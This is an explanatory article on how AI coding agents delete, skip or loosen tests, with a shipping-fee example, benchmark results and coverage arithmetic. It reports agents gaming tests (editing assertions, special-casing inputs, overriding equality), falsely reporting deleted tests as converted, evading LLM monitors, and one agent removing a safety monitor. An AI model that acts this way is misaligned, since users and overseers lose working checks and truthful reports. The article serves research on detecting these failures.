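# Coverage, code review and mutation testing as ways to detect tests weakened by AI coding agents

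## What does it mean for a test suite to degrade?

A software test is a short piece of code that runs another piece of code and checks the result. Large projects keep hundreds or thousands of tests, together called the test suite, and run them whenever somebody changes the program. AI coding agents now write many of those changes. A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to edit files, run commands and read the output, repeating these steps until the task looks complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) cites a count of 128,018 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, 22% to 29% of which showed traces of coding agents in February 2026.

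People mostly judge an agent's work by whether the tests pass, and the agent can often edit those tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer who complained that an AI assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". Software teams already have three routine practices that might catch this. Coverage measures the share of the program's lines that the tests run, code review has someone check the changes, and mutation testing plants small faults in the program and counts how many make a test fail. How well each practice works depends on what a test does and how it can stop doing that.

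### Tests, pull requests and the automatic run

A course reading from MIT describes testing as running a program on carefully chosen inputs and checking the results. An automated test does this in code. According to *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on how Google tests its software, the test sets up an environment, calls the program, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. In Bender's example, the test has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and compares the answer with -3. That comparison is the assertion, which researchers also call the oracle. If it is false, the test fails. The steps before the assertion only produce a result to compare.

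Suppose an online shop has a function that works out the delivery charge. It takes the order total and whether the buyer is a member:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The body has five statements: two conditions, one raise (which stops the function with an error) and two returns. Four tests check it.

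| Test | Total | Member | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | -1 | no | an error |
| T2 | 50 | no | 0 |
| T3 | 20 | yes | 0 |
| T4 | 49 | no | 5 |

In code, the assertion of T4 reads `assert shipping_fee(49, False) == 5`.

The totals 50 and 49 sit on either side of the free-delivery threshold, so T2 and T4 together determine it exactly, at least for whole-number totals. Tests need such carefully chosen values because nobody can try every input. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers already allows 2^64 combinations. MIT points out that software can work across a wide range of inputs and then fail at a single boundary point. The Pentium processor's division bug affected about one division in nine billion. In a suite this sparse, often only one test checks a given rule.

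Programmers on a shared project rarely edit the common copy directly. They open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before someone merges it. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which lists the lines added (marked with a plus) and removed (marked with a minus) in both the program and its tests. Opening the pull request usually also starts an automatic run of the test suite. The run is green if no test fails and red if any does, and many projects do not allow merging when the run is red.

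### Why a green run cannot show the damage

Let P(t) be the set of all versions of the program that pass test t. A suite of tests t1 to tn passes on exactly the versions in P(t1) ∩ … ∩ P(tn). Deleting a test drops one of the sets being intersected, and loosening an assertion enlarges one of them. Either way, the intersection grows or stays the same, so a program that passed before the edit still passes, and one that failed may now pass. The suite's pass or fail result therefore doesn't show whether anyone removed or loosened a test.

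Four edits to the shipping example show the same thing in miniature.

| Edit | What changes | The run afterwards | A fault that the suite used to catch and now accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | T1 deleted | T2, T3 and T4 pass | A negative total gets a fee of 5 instead of an error |
| B | T2 deleted | T1, T3 and T4 pass | Non-members never get free delivery, however large the order |
| C | T4 only asserts that the result is not `None` (Python's "no value") | All four pass | A non-member with a total of 49 pays 500, or pays nothing |
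| D | The code returns 4 instead of 5, and T4 expects 4 | All four pass | A fee of 4, if the fee should be 5 |

The test run still passes after each of the four edits. After edit C, T4 still calls the function with the same input, but it is now a weakened test, meaning that it runs but accepts behaviour it used to reject. Almost anything other than a crash or a missing result will pass.

Tests like that turn up in real agent work. For one task, *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, replaced the entire body of a mail-handling function in the document manager paperless-ngx with a line that returns 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written a test for that function with three assertions, one of them that the result equals 0. All three passed on the replaced version. The agent had not damaged anything, since the test was new, but the test added almost nothing to the suite.

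*FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents build features over several stages, also shows how little a passing test run can mean. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agents can neither read nor edit, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Stages that passed the agent's own tests were thus only about two percentage points more likely to succeed than stages overall. Tests that check too little can produce this result even if no one has weakened them.

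### Reward hacking and degradation

An agent that deletes a failing test to get a green run is doing what researchers call reward hacking, which means meeting the measured criterion of success without doing the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish a true reward function R, which scores what people want, from an imperfect proxy R̃, which scores what people can measure. Reward hacking occurs when optimising R̃ leads to poor performance on R. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, and they show that over the set of all stochastic policies (all possible rules for choosing actions, including random ones) this holds only if one of the two functions is constant. A constant proxy is useless because it scores everything the same.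 So in principle any informative proxy can be hacked, though the theorem does not establish how often a particular agent will do so.

For a coding agent, the proxy is a passing test run, and the true reward is a program that does what the task asked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes reward hacking as output that passes the test suite without solving the task.

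A test suite degrades when a change leaves it checking less of the intended behaviour than before, whatever the motive. Degradation can overlap with reward hacking, but each can occur without the other. Zhong and colleagues found models that hacked the reward by passing impossible tests without touching a test file. Some wrote code that recognised the exact test input and returned the expected value, while others returned an object whose equality operator always returns "true". Conversely, a developer who deletes a confusing test during a clean-up degrades the suite with no score to gain. Google's guide to unit testing describes how this happens: a test fails years after its author has left, nobody can tell what it was for, and eventually someone removes it.

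Researchers studying reward hacking have used other criteria. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies edits by the act, counting any that modify, delete or narrow assertions or expected values, regardless of outcome. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) classifies them by purpose, using a language model to label each edit according to whether the code is meant to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general implementation. Both criteria make sense in their settings, where the rules forbade the agent to change the tests, but they fit ordinary development badly. Programmers often change tests for good reasons, so a rule based on the act would flag a lot of honest work. A rule based on purpose is hard to apply because a pull request does not reliably reveal what its author,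 human or machine, intended, and that intent makes no difference to how much money a shop loses when it undercharges for delivery.

Defining degradation by effect has a price, though. One has to know what the intended behaviour is.

### The forms that degradation takes

The bluntest way to degrade a test suite is to delete a single test, as in edits A and B, or a whole file. Adding a one-line skip marker above a test has the same effect, since the test stays in the file but the test runner doesn't run it. A related marker labels a test as expected to fail, so that its failure no longer causes the run to fail.

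An agent can also narrow which tests run without changing a test file, so someone reading only the test files would see every test still in place. The Qwen Team lists test runner configuration files, automated run settings, timeouts, retries and test selection as places where this happens.

Loosened assertions are harder to spot. Edit C is a crude example. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes a subtler one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. An agent's new test asserted that every threshold was at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of every real number. The agent evidently needed "and" instead of "or", and *FrogNano* acknowledges that such a test may be an honest mistake. An agent can also keep a test from failing by wrapping its only assertion in code that suppresses the failure.

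Changing an expected value makes the assertion check for a different answer but leaves it just as strict. T4 in edit D still accepts only one number. Some tests keep the expected result in a separate file, called a snapshot or "golden" file, that records earlier output. For these tests, the change may only involve re-recording whatever the program now produces.

A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of some real part of the program. Suppose the shop also has a test of its whole checkout, which calls `shipping_fee`. If someone replaces `shipping_fee` in that test with a mock that always returns 5, the test will pass no matter what the real function does. Google gives the example of a test that checks that the program made the call to save a new user to a database. The test still passes if a bug deletes the record a moment later. Mocks are a normal tool and useful when the real part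 is slow or unpredictable, so adding one doesn't prove harm. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests, compared with 26% for others.

In the last form, nobody edits the test. A stale test still passes but no longer checks how the changed code should behave. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library that parses web pages. A developer changed how the library indents its output, and several tests failed at once because the expected text no longer matched. Another test, `unwrap()`, still passed because it stripped the line breaks from both texts before comparing them, so it could not detect a change that consisted of line breaks. The developer later rewrote it to compare the formatted output directly. The paper uses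 the term "test suite degradation" for the slow build-up of such neglect, which can happen without bad intent.

The shipping example can go stale in the same way. If the shop raises its free-delivery threshold from 50 to 60, T2 fails and someone changes its total to 60. T4, with its total of 49, still passes, so nobody notices it. But the two tests' totals are now eleven apart, and if a programmer types 55 for the threshold by mistake, the suite will still pass. In terms of the sets above, the set of correct programs has changed while P(T4) has stayed the same.

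### When changing a test is the right thing to do

Under Google's guide, an existing test should be edited only when the required behaviour changes, not because of refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does), a bug fix or a new feature. By that strict standard, an agent asked to tidy up `shipping_fee` should not have made any of the edits A to D.

Practice is less neat, as the same guide acknowledges. A test can fail because the program is wrong or because the test is, and many tests are brittle, meaning that they break when a harmless change alters an internal detail they depend on. Repairing brittle tests does not weaken the suite, and deleting tests does not always weaken it either. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs, in which Pinto and colleagues found that developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired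 them, usually because the code those tests exercised no longer existed. Skipping a test can also be legitimate. The Qwen Team describes an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser that planned a marker to skip certain tests on versions of an underlying library that lacked the feature in question. The same kind of marker could record a true incompatibility or hide a failure.

Some tasks plainly require changes to existing tests. In a case from *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a class in a trading bot gains a field for the date and time, and the correct update makes the existing test supply that field and check it. FrogNano describes a case in the symbolic-mathematics library SymPy, where a test expected an error when the minimum function received no arguments. An agent replaced the expected error with an expected value. The correct fix for the issue removed that error, so the old test would have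 rejected the fix, although out of context the change looks like an agent silencing a check.

Edit D belongs with these, or does not. Its diff, reduced to the lines that change, is this:

```diff
-    return 5
+    return 4

-    assert shipping_fee(49, False) == 5
+    assert shipping_fee(49, False) == 4
```

If the task was to cut the delivery fee to 4, this change is correct, and T4 had to be updated. If the task was to make the function faster, the agent introduced a wrong price and changed the only test that would have caught it. The code and tests, both before and after the change, are identical in the two cases, so any measurement based only on them must give the same result for both. This includes coverage, mutation scores and the judgment of a reviewer who sees only the diff.

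The specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, distinguishes the cases. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark on this fact. In one task, they changed an expected value from 2 to 3 while the written description still implied 2, and told the agents to give the description priority, so passing the altered test meant violating the description. Their altered line looks exactly like the one in edit D. FrogNano's rubric judges a test edit by whether the known correct solution makes the new assertion true, so that solution, rather than a written description, stands in for the specification. Benchmarks come with such a solution, but for an ordinary pull request, a reviewer can consult only the task description, which may be two lines long, and the person who wrote it.

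## How often do coding agents delete or weaken tests?

Published figures range from under 1% to 100%, but they count different things, so they don't contradict each other. The highest come from experiments in which researchers give an agent a task it cannot finish honestly. These experiments show what an agent will do in that situation, but not how often it does the same in ordinary work. Logs of real coding sessions are closer to ordinary work, but a person or, more often, another language model has to judge each session. Agents' merged pull requests are plentiful, and researchers can compare them with human work in the same project, but they include only changes that someone accepted.

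### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Zhong and colleagues built their October 2025 benchmark, ImpossibleBench, from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles whose solutions each fit in one file, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from large projects. They had a language model alter each task's tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces the expected value in a single test, like the changed assertion in edit D. A conflicting change keeps the original assertion and adds a copy that expects a different result for the same input. T4 in the shipping example would then require the fee to be both 4 and 5.

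The language model sometimes altered a test incorrectly, so Zhong and colleagues ran every altered SWE-bench test against the known correct fix and the unmodified program, and discarded any test that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks in each version. The 103 puzzles had no standard solutions to run, so they were included without this check.

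The agents could read and edit the test files on the SWE-bench tasks, and on both sets of tasks they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. They were told in capital letters not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a test that conflicted with the description. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so any pass is a violation, which the paper calls cheating.

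GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%, while the average across all eight models was 38%. Models cheated far less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All these results are for models from 2025.

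These rates also include cheating that leaves the tests unchanged. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats: editing tests, recognising the test's input, overriding the equality operator, and counting calls so that the same input could give different answers. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly recognised the input. So GPT-5's 76% largely reflects programs that cheated without changing the test files, while Opus 4.1's 50% mostly reflects edited tests.

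Editing a test does not always weaken the suite. In one of the paper's examples, from scikit-learn, the altered test asserted that two objects were not the same object. Claude Sonnet 3.7 flipped the assertion to require that they be the same, and added a comment explaining why. Because the assertion had only two possible forms and the altered test used the wrong one, the flip corrected the test. The agent broke a plain instruction, and a benchmark of obedience should count that, but the suite checked more of the intended behaviour afterwards. The same holds for any edit that restores the original value in a one-off task. The classification by method puts all test edits in a single category, including these repairs.

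Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating across ten kinds of work. They argue that contradictory tests can prompt repairs that the agent openly discloses, and that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what it is expected to do. They therefore kept obvious contradictions out of their own tasks.

The effect of wording partly supports the objection. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues replaced loose instructions with strict ones. The loosest version asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so much of that 92% may reflect a guess about which mattered more. On SWE-bench, however, strict wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Confusion about priorities cannot explain much of these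 remaining rates, because the strict instructions made the priorities clear.

Letting the agent end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that asks for a human worked better for some models. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Locking the tests and watching the agent

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the test files. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. When the tests were read-only (the experimenters undid any edits before scoring), performance on the solvable versions recovered. Opus 4.1 mostly cheated by editing tests, so, as one would expect, read-only access cut its cheating rate considerably. Agents could still cheat by recognising the test's input or overriding an operator.

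The paper then tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, as monitors that read the full record of a run and decide whether the agent cheated. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In some of the cases the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible justification for its code. One task asked the agent to make the web framework Django use a newer database setting in place of a deprecated one, and the altered test required the deprecated setting to take precedence whenever both were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the deprecated setting and described this as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted it. The monitor had the agent's whole working record, which most pull request reviewers don't see.

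### Repeats on 2026 models

Two later experiments reuse the idea on newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reran the puzzle half of the benchmark on three Claude 5.5 models and let them edit the test file. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. In every run that cheated, the model added a special case to the program, and none of these runs ended with an edited test.

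For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. They told the agents that a task would count as accepted once all the tests passed, and not to modify the test file. Each model completed 120 runs, some with added pressure such as criticism for repeated failure or a threat of shutdown.

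| Model | Runs with any cheating (of 120) | Runs with an edited test file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In total, 467 runs involved cheating, and 27 of those (about 6%) included an edit to a test file. After one such edit, Qwen reported that it had "fixed a bug in test_solution.py". One of the tests in that file did contradict the description, so this edit too may have repaired the test, though that was forbidden, rather than damaged it.

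Wording mattered even more here. When Ozer and Nti told the agents to give the description priority, leave the bad test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. Sonnet 5.5 did not cheat in any run of these tasks, but it cheated on 43% of the one-off tasks in Ghosh's experiment. Cheating rates depend at least as much on the set-up as on the model.

The two experiments are too narrow to show that newer agents have stopped editing tests and now add special cases to the program instead. Both use small, self-contained functions, where a special case takes only one line. The many test edits of 2025 came from large projects with long test files, which neither experiment includes.

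*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) includes a smaller, less contrived set of runs called the "coding atlas". The agent gets a small repository (a project's stored files) and a one-line instruction. It can do the job correctly or take a shortcut that looks finished, and a hidden check detects which it did. In one kind of scenario, a test conflicts with the code, and the agent has to find out which is wrong. Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and agent software through six scenarios, three times each, and compared what the agent changed on disk with what it claimed.

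Few agents took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most combinations never did so in 12 runs, and the two worst, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did it twice. The count pools several scenarios, so it gives no separate rate for cases where the test and code disagree. Twelve runs is also a small sample. An agent that took the shortcut one time in five would have about a 7% chance of never doing so in 12 independent runs (0.8 to the power of 12). With 14 combinations in the panel, it would not be surprising if one or two had clean records by chance.

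### What happens in real sessions

In real use nobody plants a contradiction, so researchers have to search for misbehaviour without knowing where it is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 recorded sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

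Zhang looked for overselling success and monitor evasion. Overselling success means making false or overconfident statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. Monitor evasion means weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. A language model used a written rubric for each behaviour to judge whether it was present in a session, whether that judgement was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or consequential, such as when the agent pushed unreviewed code straight to a live system. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers corrected them by hand, mainly to avoid calling innocent sessions severe.

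| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat (public) | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one published case, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. One test in `resume_test.go` kept failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the removal and added that most of the core functionality remained intact. But in its summary, it told the user, with a green tick, that the integration tests had been converted, and it listed 16 converted tests in that file. A user who read only the summary would have had no reason to open the diff.

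Zhang classifies this case as overselling because the agent's report was false. An agent that deleted a test and admitted it would not fall into that category. Both categories also include behaviour unrelated to tests, such as merging a pull request without authorisation or claiming an approval that a reviewing agent never gave. The true rate of test tampering could therefore be higher or lower than the figures near 2%, but they do show that agents sometimes delete or disable tests in normal use without disclosing it.

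The gap between the two collections is harder to interpret because the users, tasks and mix of models all differed. The same rubrics found almost nothing severe in Transluce's own sessions, so the 2% rate does not hold for coding agents in general. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random share of the sessions. The true rates may be higher than the judges found. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested on large projects missed between a third and three fifths of known cheats, and Zhang tuned the rubrics to avoid false alarms, which tends to make them miss some real cases.

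Individual incidents show what can happen, but not how often. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor during routine engineering and replaced the test that required the monitor with one that required its absence.

### What ends up in merged pull requests

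The largest body of evidence is the comparison by Milanese and colleagues, published in October 2026. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. A coding agent had left a trace in 18,375 of them, such as a telltale branch name or an agent listed as co-author. They call these pull requests agent-supported because a developer usually took part as well. The other 95,759 had no such trace, though some may have involved an agent that left none.

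Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the odds that an agent-supported pull request changes test code are 1.65 times as high as for a human-authored one. Across all repositories together, the shares are nearly equal, at 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests, but this comparison doesn't account for agents doing more of their work in projects that test less.

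Milanese and colleagues therefore fitted models that compare like with like. Let p be the probability that a pull request does something, say, deletes at least one test. In simplified form the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_r + b_r · A + c · log(size)

where A is 1 for an agent-supported pull request and 0 otherwise, and size is the number of changed lines. Each repository r has its own baseline a_r and its own difference b_r between the two groups. If b is the average of the b_r, then e^b is the odds ratio. A value of 0.5 means that the odds are half as high with an agent involved, which for something as rare as deleting a test is close to half the probability.

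For deletions, the odds ratio was below 1 in every setting.

| Tests deleted | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Human-authored | Agent-supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In pull requests that change only tests | 0.51 (0.38–0.69) | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| Alongside program changes, with no link found between test and change | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Alongside program changes, where the test calls the changed code | 0.77 (0.66–0.91) | 4.6% | 3.7% |

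The percentages are the model's estimates for a typical repository. Agent-supported pull requests also modify existing tests less often (odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76) and add new ones more often (1.50 to 1.58).

So merged agent work does not show widespread test deletion. This is limited reassurance, because the count treats every deletion alike. A developer who removes twenty obsolete tests and an agent that removes the one test it could not satisfy each add one pull request to the count. In the table, the gap between developers and agents is smallest where the deleted test called code that the same pull request changed. Such deletions are often unavoidable, for instance because the tested function no longer exists. The gap is wider for other deletions, which are more a matter of choice. Milanese and colleagues suggest that agents may delete tests mainly when the change forces them to, though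 they did not check whether the tested code had been removed.

#### Tests that lose every assertion

Tests that are weakened but not deleted are harder to count automatically. Milanese and colleagues counted the most obvious cases, in which a modified test had at least one explicit check before the pull request and none after it. They found this in 458 (0.79%) of the tests modified by agent-supported pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified by human-authored ones.

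On those raw figures, agents look about 1.6 times as bad as developers. The within-repository model gives the opposite result, with odds only 0.008 times as high in a typical repository when an agent is involved. Both results can hold because most pull requests lose no assertions and a few lose a great many. A single pull request that removed 200 tests would account for almost half of the agents' total. The model gives agents far lower odds than developers in most repositories, but higher odds in an estimated 22%. In seven of those, the difference is statistically clear.

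Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. One average can't describe a pattern in which a few projects go strongly one way and most go the other. They also could not estimate how much the losses vary between individual pull requests, so the reported interval is probably too narrow. They counted only assertions in the test's own body, so if someone tidies a file by moving the checks into a shared helper function, every test in it seems to lose its assertions while checking exactly what it did before. Such a clean-up would produce the same clusters, and nobody inspected the 2,116 cases to separate clean-ups from weakened tests. Their conclusion is right, so the 0.79% should not be cited as a rate of sabotage.

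The measure misses subtler weakening. After edit C of the shipping example, T4 still has an assertion (that the result is not `None`), so it would not count as a loss. Edit C would show up as one assertion removed and one added, as would edit D or any legitimate correction of an expected value. Agent-supported and human-authored pull requests remove or rewrite assertions about equally often (odds ratio 1.01). Agent-supported pull requests add at least one assertion somewhat more often, in 23.5% of the tests they modify against 19.6% for human-authored ones, but these figures also include rewritten assertions.

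#### Coverage of the merged work

Milanese and colleagues also tried to build each project and run its tests before and after every pull request that touched test code. This worked for 3,619 pull requests in 95 repositories. Among the pull requests that also changed program code, the tests ran 51.3% of the newly added program lines when an agent was involved and 48.1% when none was. The data are compatible with coverage of new lines being anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower with agents to about 9 points higher.

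The one difference that stood out was in pull requests that change only tests. In these, the tests from agent-supported work ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched (units of Java code that group related functions), compared with 55.6% for human-authored work. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs repeating. It also has no bearing on the lost assertions, because a test without its assertions still runs the same lines.

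#### What the merge filters out

These findings cover only merged changes. Milanese and colleagues chose these because they are what a project has accepted, and because most of their measurements compare the project before and after a change. As a result, the data miss test deletions that were caught in review. If a reviewer rejects a pull request because an agent deleted a test, the pull request is excluded. If the agent restores the test at the reviewer's request and the pull request is merged, it is included, but comparing the versions before and after the merge doesn't reveal the deletion. Earlier work that Milanese and colleagues cite found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones, so looking only at merged changes probably excludes a larger share of agents' work.

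Nobody knows how strict the review is. Half of the agent-supported pull requests were merged within about 36 minutes of being opened, compared with a median of 9.7 hours for human-authored ones. Some of the quick merges may have followed a careful look at a small change, or a review done before the pull request was opened, while others may have had hardly any review. The figures therefore describe what agents and their human colleagues together let into a project, and don't measure what agents attempt.

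They also come from one language and mostly from small, young projects (the median repository had three contributors). Developers also choose which jobs to give agents. If they give agents new features and keep the awkward clean-ups for themselves, agents will delete fewer tests regardless of their tendency to delete them.

### Tests that nobody touches

If agents add more tests and revise fewer, old tests may go stale. Counting edits can't reveal this, because a stale test is one that should have changed but didn't. Shang and colleagues built a benchmark that addresses this problem by comparing agents with developers.

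They started from real commits in which a developer had changed both the program and its tests. They applied the program changes, held back the test changes, and asked an agent to find which existing tests needed attention and where new ones were missing. They treated the developer's own test changes as the correct answers. A test counted as stale if it still passed on the changed program but the developer had updated it anyway, as in the jsoup example. From 67,670 commits, they kept 314 tasks across ten Java projects and ran seven combinations of agent software and model on them.

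Each agent's F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the flagged tests that the developer had also changed, and recall (R), the share of the developer's changes that the agent found.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

All seven combinations scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall, and the average for stale tests was about 36%. An agent would score about 36% if it flagged ten tests and four of them were among the twelve that the developer had changed.

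A low score does not measure how often agents damage tests. The answer key is one developer's judgment, and an agent that revised a different but equally outdated test would lose points for it. The benchmark also contains only stale tests that a developer eventually noticed, which are presumably the easier ones. Still, the way the agents worked explains the weakness well enough. Shang and colleagues found in the run records that the agents ran the tests, examined the failures, fixed them and ran the tests again. This works well for broken tests, but a stale test never fails, so this process misses it. A stale test also leaves nothing in the diff for a reviewer to object to. In the shipping example, all the tests pass once the agent has updated T2 for the new threshold, and nothing prompts it to open T4.

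## When does a drop in coverage reveal a lost test?

Deleting a test lowers line coverage if that test was the only one running some lines of the program, even when all the remaining tests pass. Often, other tests run the same lines, so coverage doesn't change. Coverage can also fall when no test has been lost.

### How a tool records coverage

A coverage tool adds a marker to each executable line, or has the language's runtime report each line as it runs. It runs the test suite and divides the number of lines that ran at least once by the number of executable lines. The tool does not record whether any test checked the result, so T4 in the shipping example would cover the same lines even if it didn't check the fee.

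For a pull request, the automatic run measures coverage before and after the change. In *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution*, Hilton, Bell and Marinov (2018) say that reviewers usually look harder at a change if it lowers overall coverage or if the tests don't run the changed lines.

These are the lines of `shipping_fee` that each test runs. (Python also runs the `def` line when it loads the file, but the count here leaves that line out.)

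| Line | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `if total < 0` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `raise ValueError(...)` | yes | | | |
| `if member or total >= 50` | | yes | yes | yes |
| `return 0` | | yes | yes | |
| `return 5` | | | | yes |

Together the four tests run all five lines, so coverage is 5/5.

### What a drop measures

Let L be the set of executable lines and c(T) the lines that at least one test in the suite T runs. Coverage is |c(T)| / |L|. Now suppose that the program stays the same and someone removes a group of tests D. The lines that stop running are those that D ran and no remaining test runs:

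U(D) = c(D) \ c(T \ D)

This set is the unique coverage of D. Assuming that the remaining tests behave as before, the drop is

coverage before − coverage after = |U(D)| / |L|

If the program doesn't change, removing tests lowers coverage by the share of executable lines that only those tests ran. If other tests run every line that the removed tests ran, coverage doesn't drop, no matter how much the removed tests checked.

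Edit A deletes T1, the only test that runs the `raise` line, and coverage falls to 4/5. Edit B deletes T2, but T3 still runs the same three lines, so coverage stays at 5/5. In edits C and D, T4 calls the function with the same input as before, so coverage stays at 5/5. Loosening an assertion normally doesn't affect coverage, but it can if the assertion itself calls program code, for instance to format the fee as text before comparing it.

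A group of tests can have more unique coverage than the sum of its members' unique coverage. Neither T2 nor T3 has any on its own, but if both are deleted, no test runs `return 0`. If an agent deleted T2 in one pull request and T3 in the next, coverage would stay the same after the first and drop by one line after the second. A reviewer would find T3's deletion in the second diff, but not T2's.

Large tests make this kind of overlap common. A single system test, which runs much of the application at once, typically covers hundreds or even thousands of methods, according to *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* from the code analysis software vendor Teamscale. Suppose the shop has one such test, which places a dozen varied orders and checks only that a confirmation page appears. It might run every line of `shipping_fee` except the `raise`. Someone could then delete T2, T3 and T4 without changing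 the coverage figure.

### How other changes hide the loss

Real pull requests rarely leave the program fixed. Take a project whose tests run 16,000 of its 20,000 executable lines.

| Change | Lines run / executable lines | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16,000 / 20,000 | 80.00% |
| Tests with 12 lines of unique coverage deleted | 15,988 / 20,000 | 79.94% |
| The same deletion, plus 100 new lines that tests run | 16,088 / 20,100 | 80.04% |
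| No deletion, 100 new lines of which tests run 51 | 16,051 / 20,100 | 79.86% |
| No deletion, 200 tested lines removed from the program | 15,800 / 19,800 | 79.80% |

In the third row the total rises although 12 lines have lost all their tests. If p is the coverage before the change, u the number of uniquely covered lines lost and n the number of new lines, all of which tests run, the total does not fall as long as

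n (1 − p) ≥ u

If a project has 80% coverage and losing a test leaves 12 more lines uncovered, adding 60 fully covered lines brings the total back to 80%. At 95% coverage, it would take 240 such lines, so total coverage reveals a lost test more reliably in a well-tested project.

The drops in the last two rows are false alarms, and both are larger than the drop in the second row, which does reveal a lost test. In the fourth row, all the old tests remain, but total coverage falls because tests run a smaller share of the new lines than of the old ones.

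### Which figure exposes the loss

The loss doesn't show in the third row because that row mixes old lines with new ones. Suppose the pull request doesn't touch the file containing the 12 lines, and tests used to run 270 of that file's 300 executable lines.

| Measure | Before | After | What a reviewer learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project coverage | 80.00% | 80.04% | Nothing is wrong |
| Diff coverage (added or edited lines only) | none | 100 of 100 | The new code runs in tests |
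| Coverage of that file | 90% | 86% | Something in this file lost its tests |
| Line-by-line comparison | 12 lines ran | The same 12 lines don't run | Which lines lost their tests |
| Coverage recorded per test | One test ran the 12 lines | That test is gone | Which lines, and which test |

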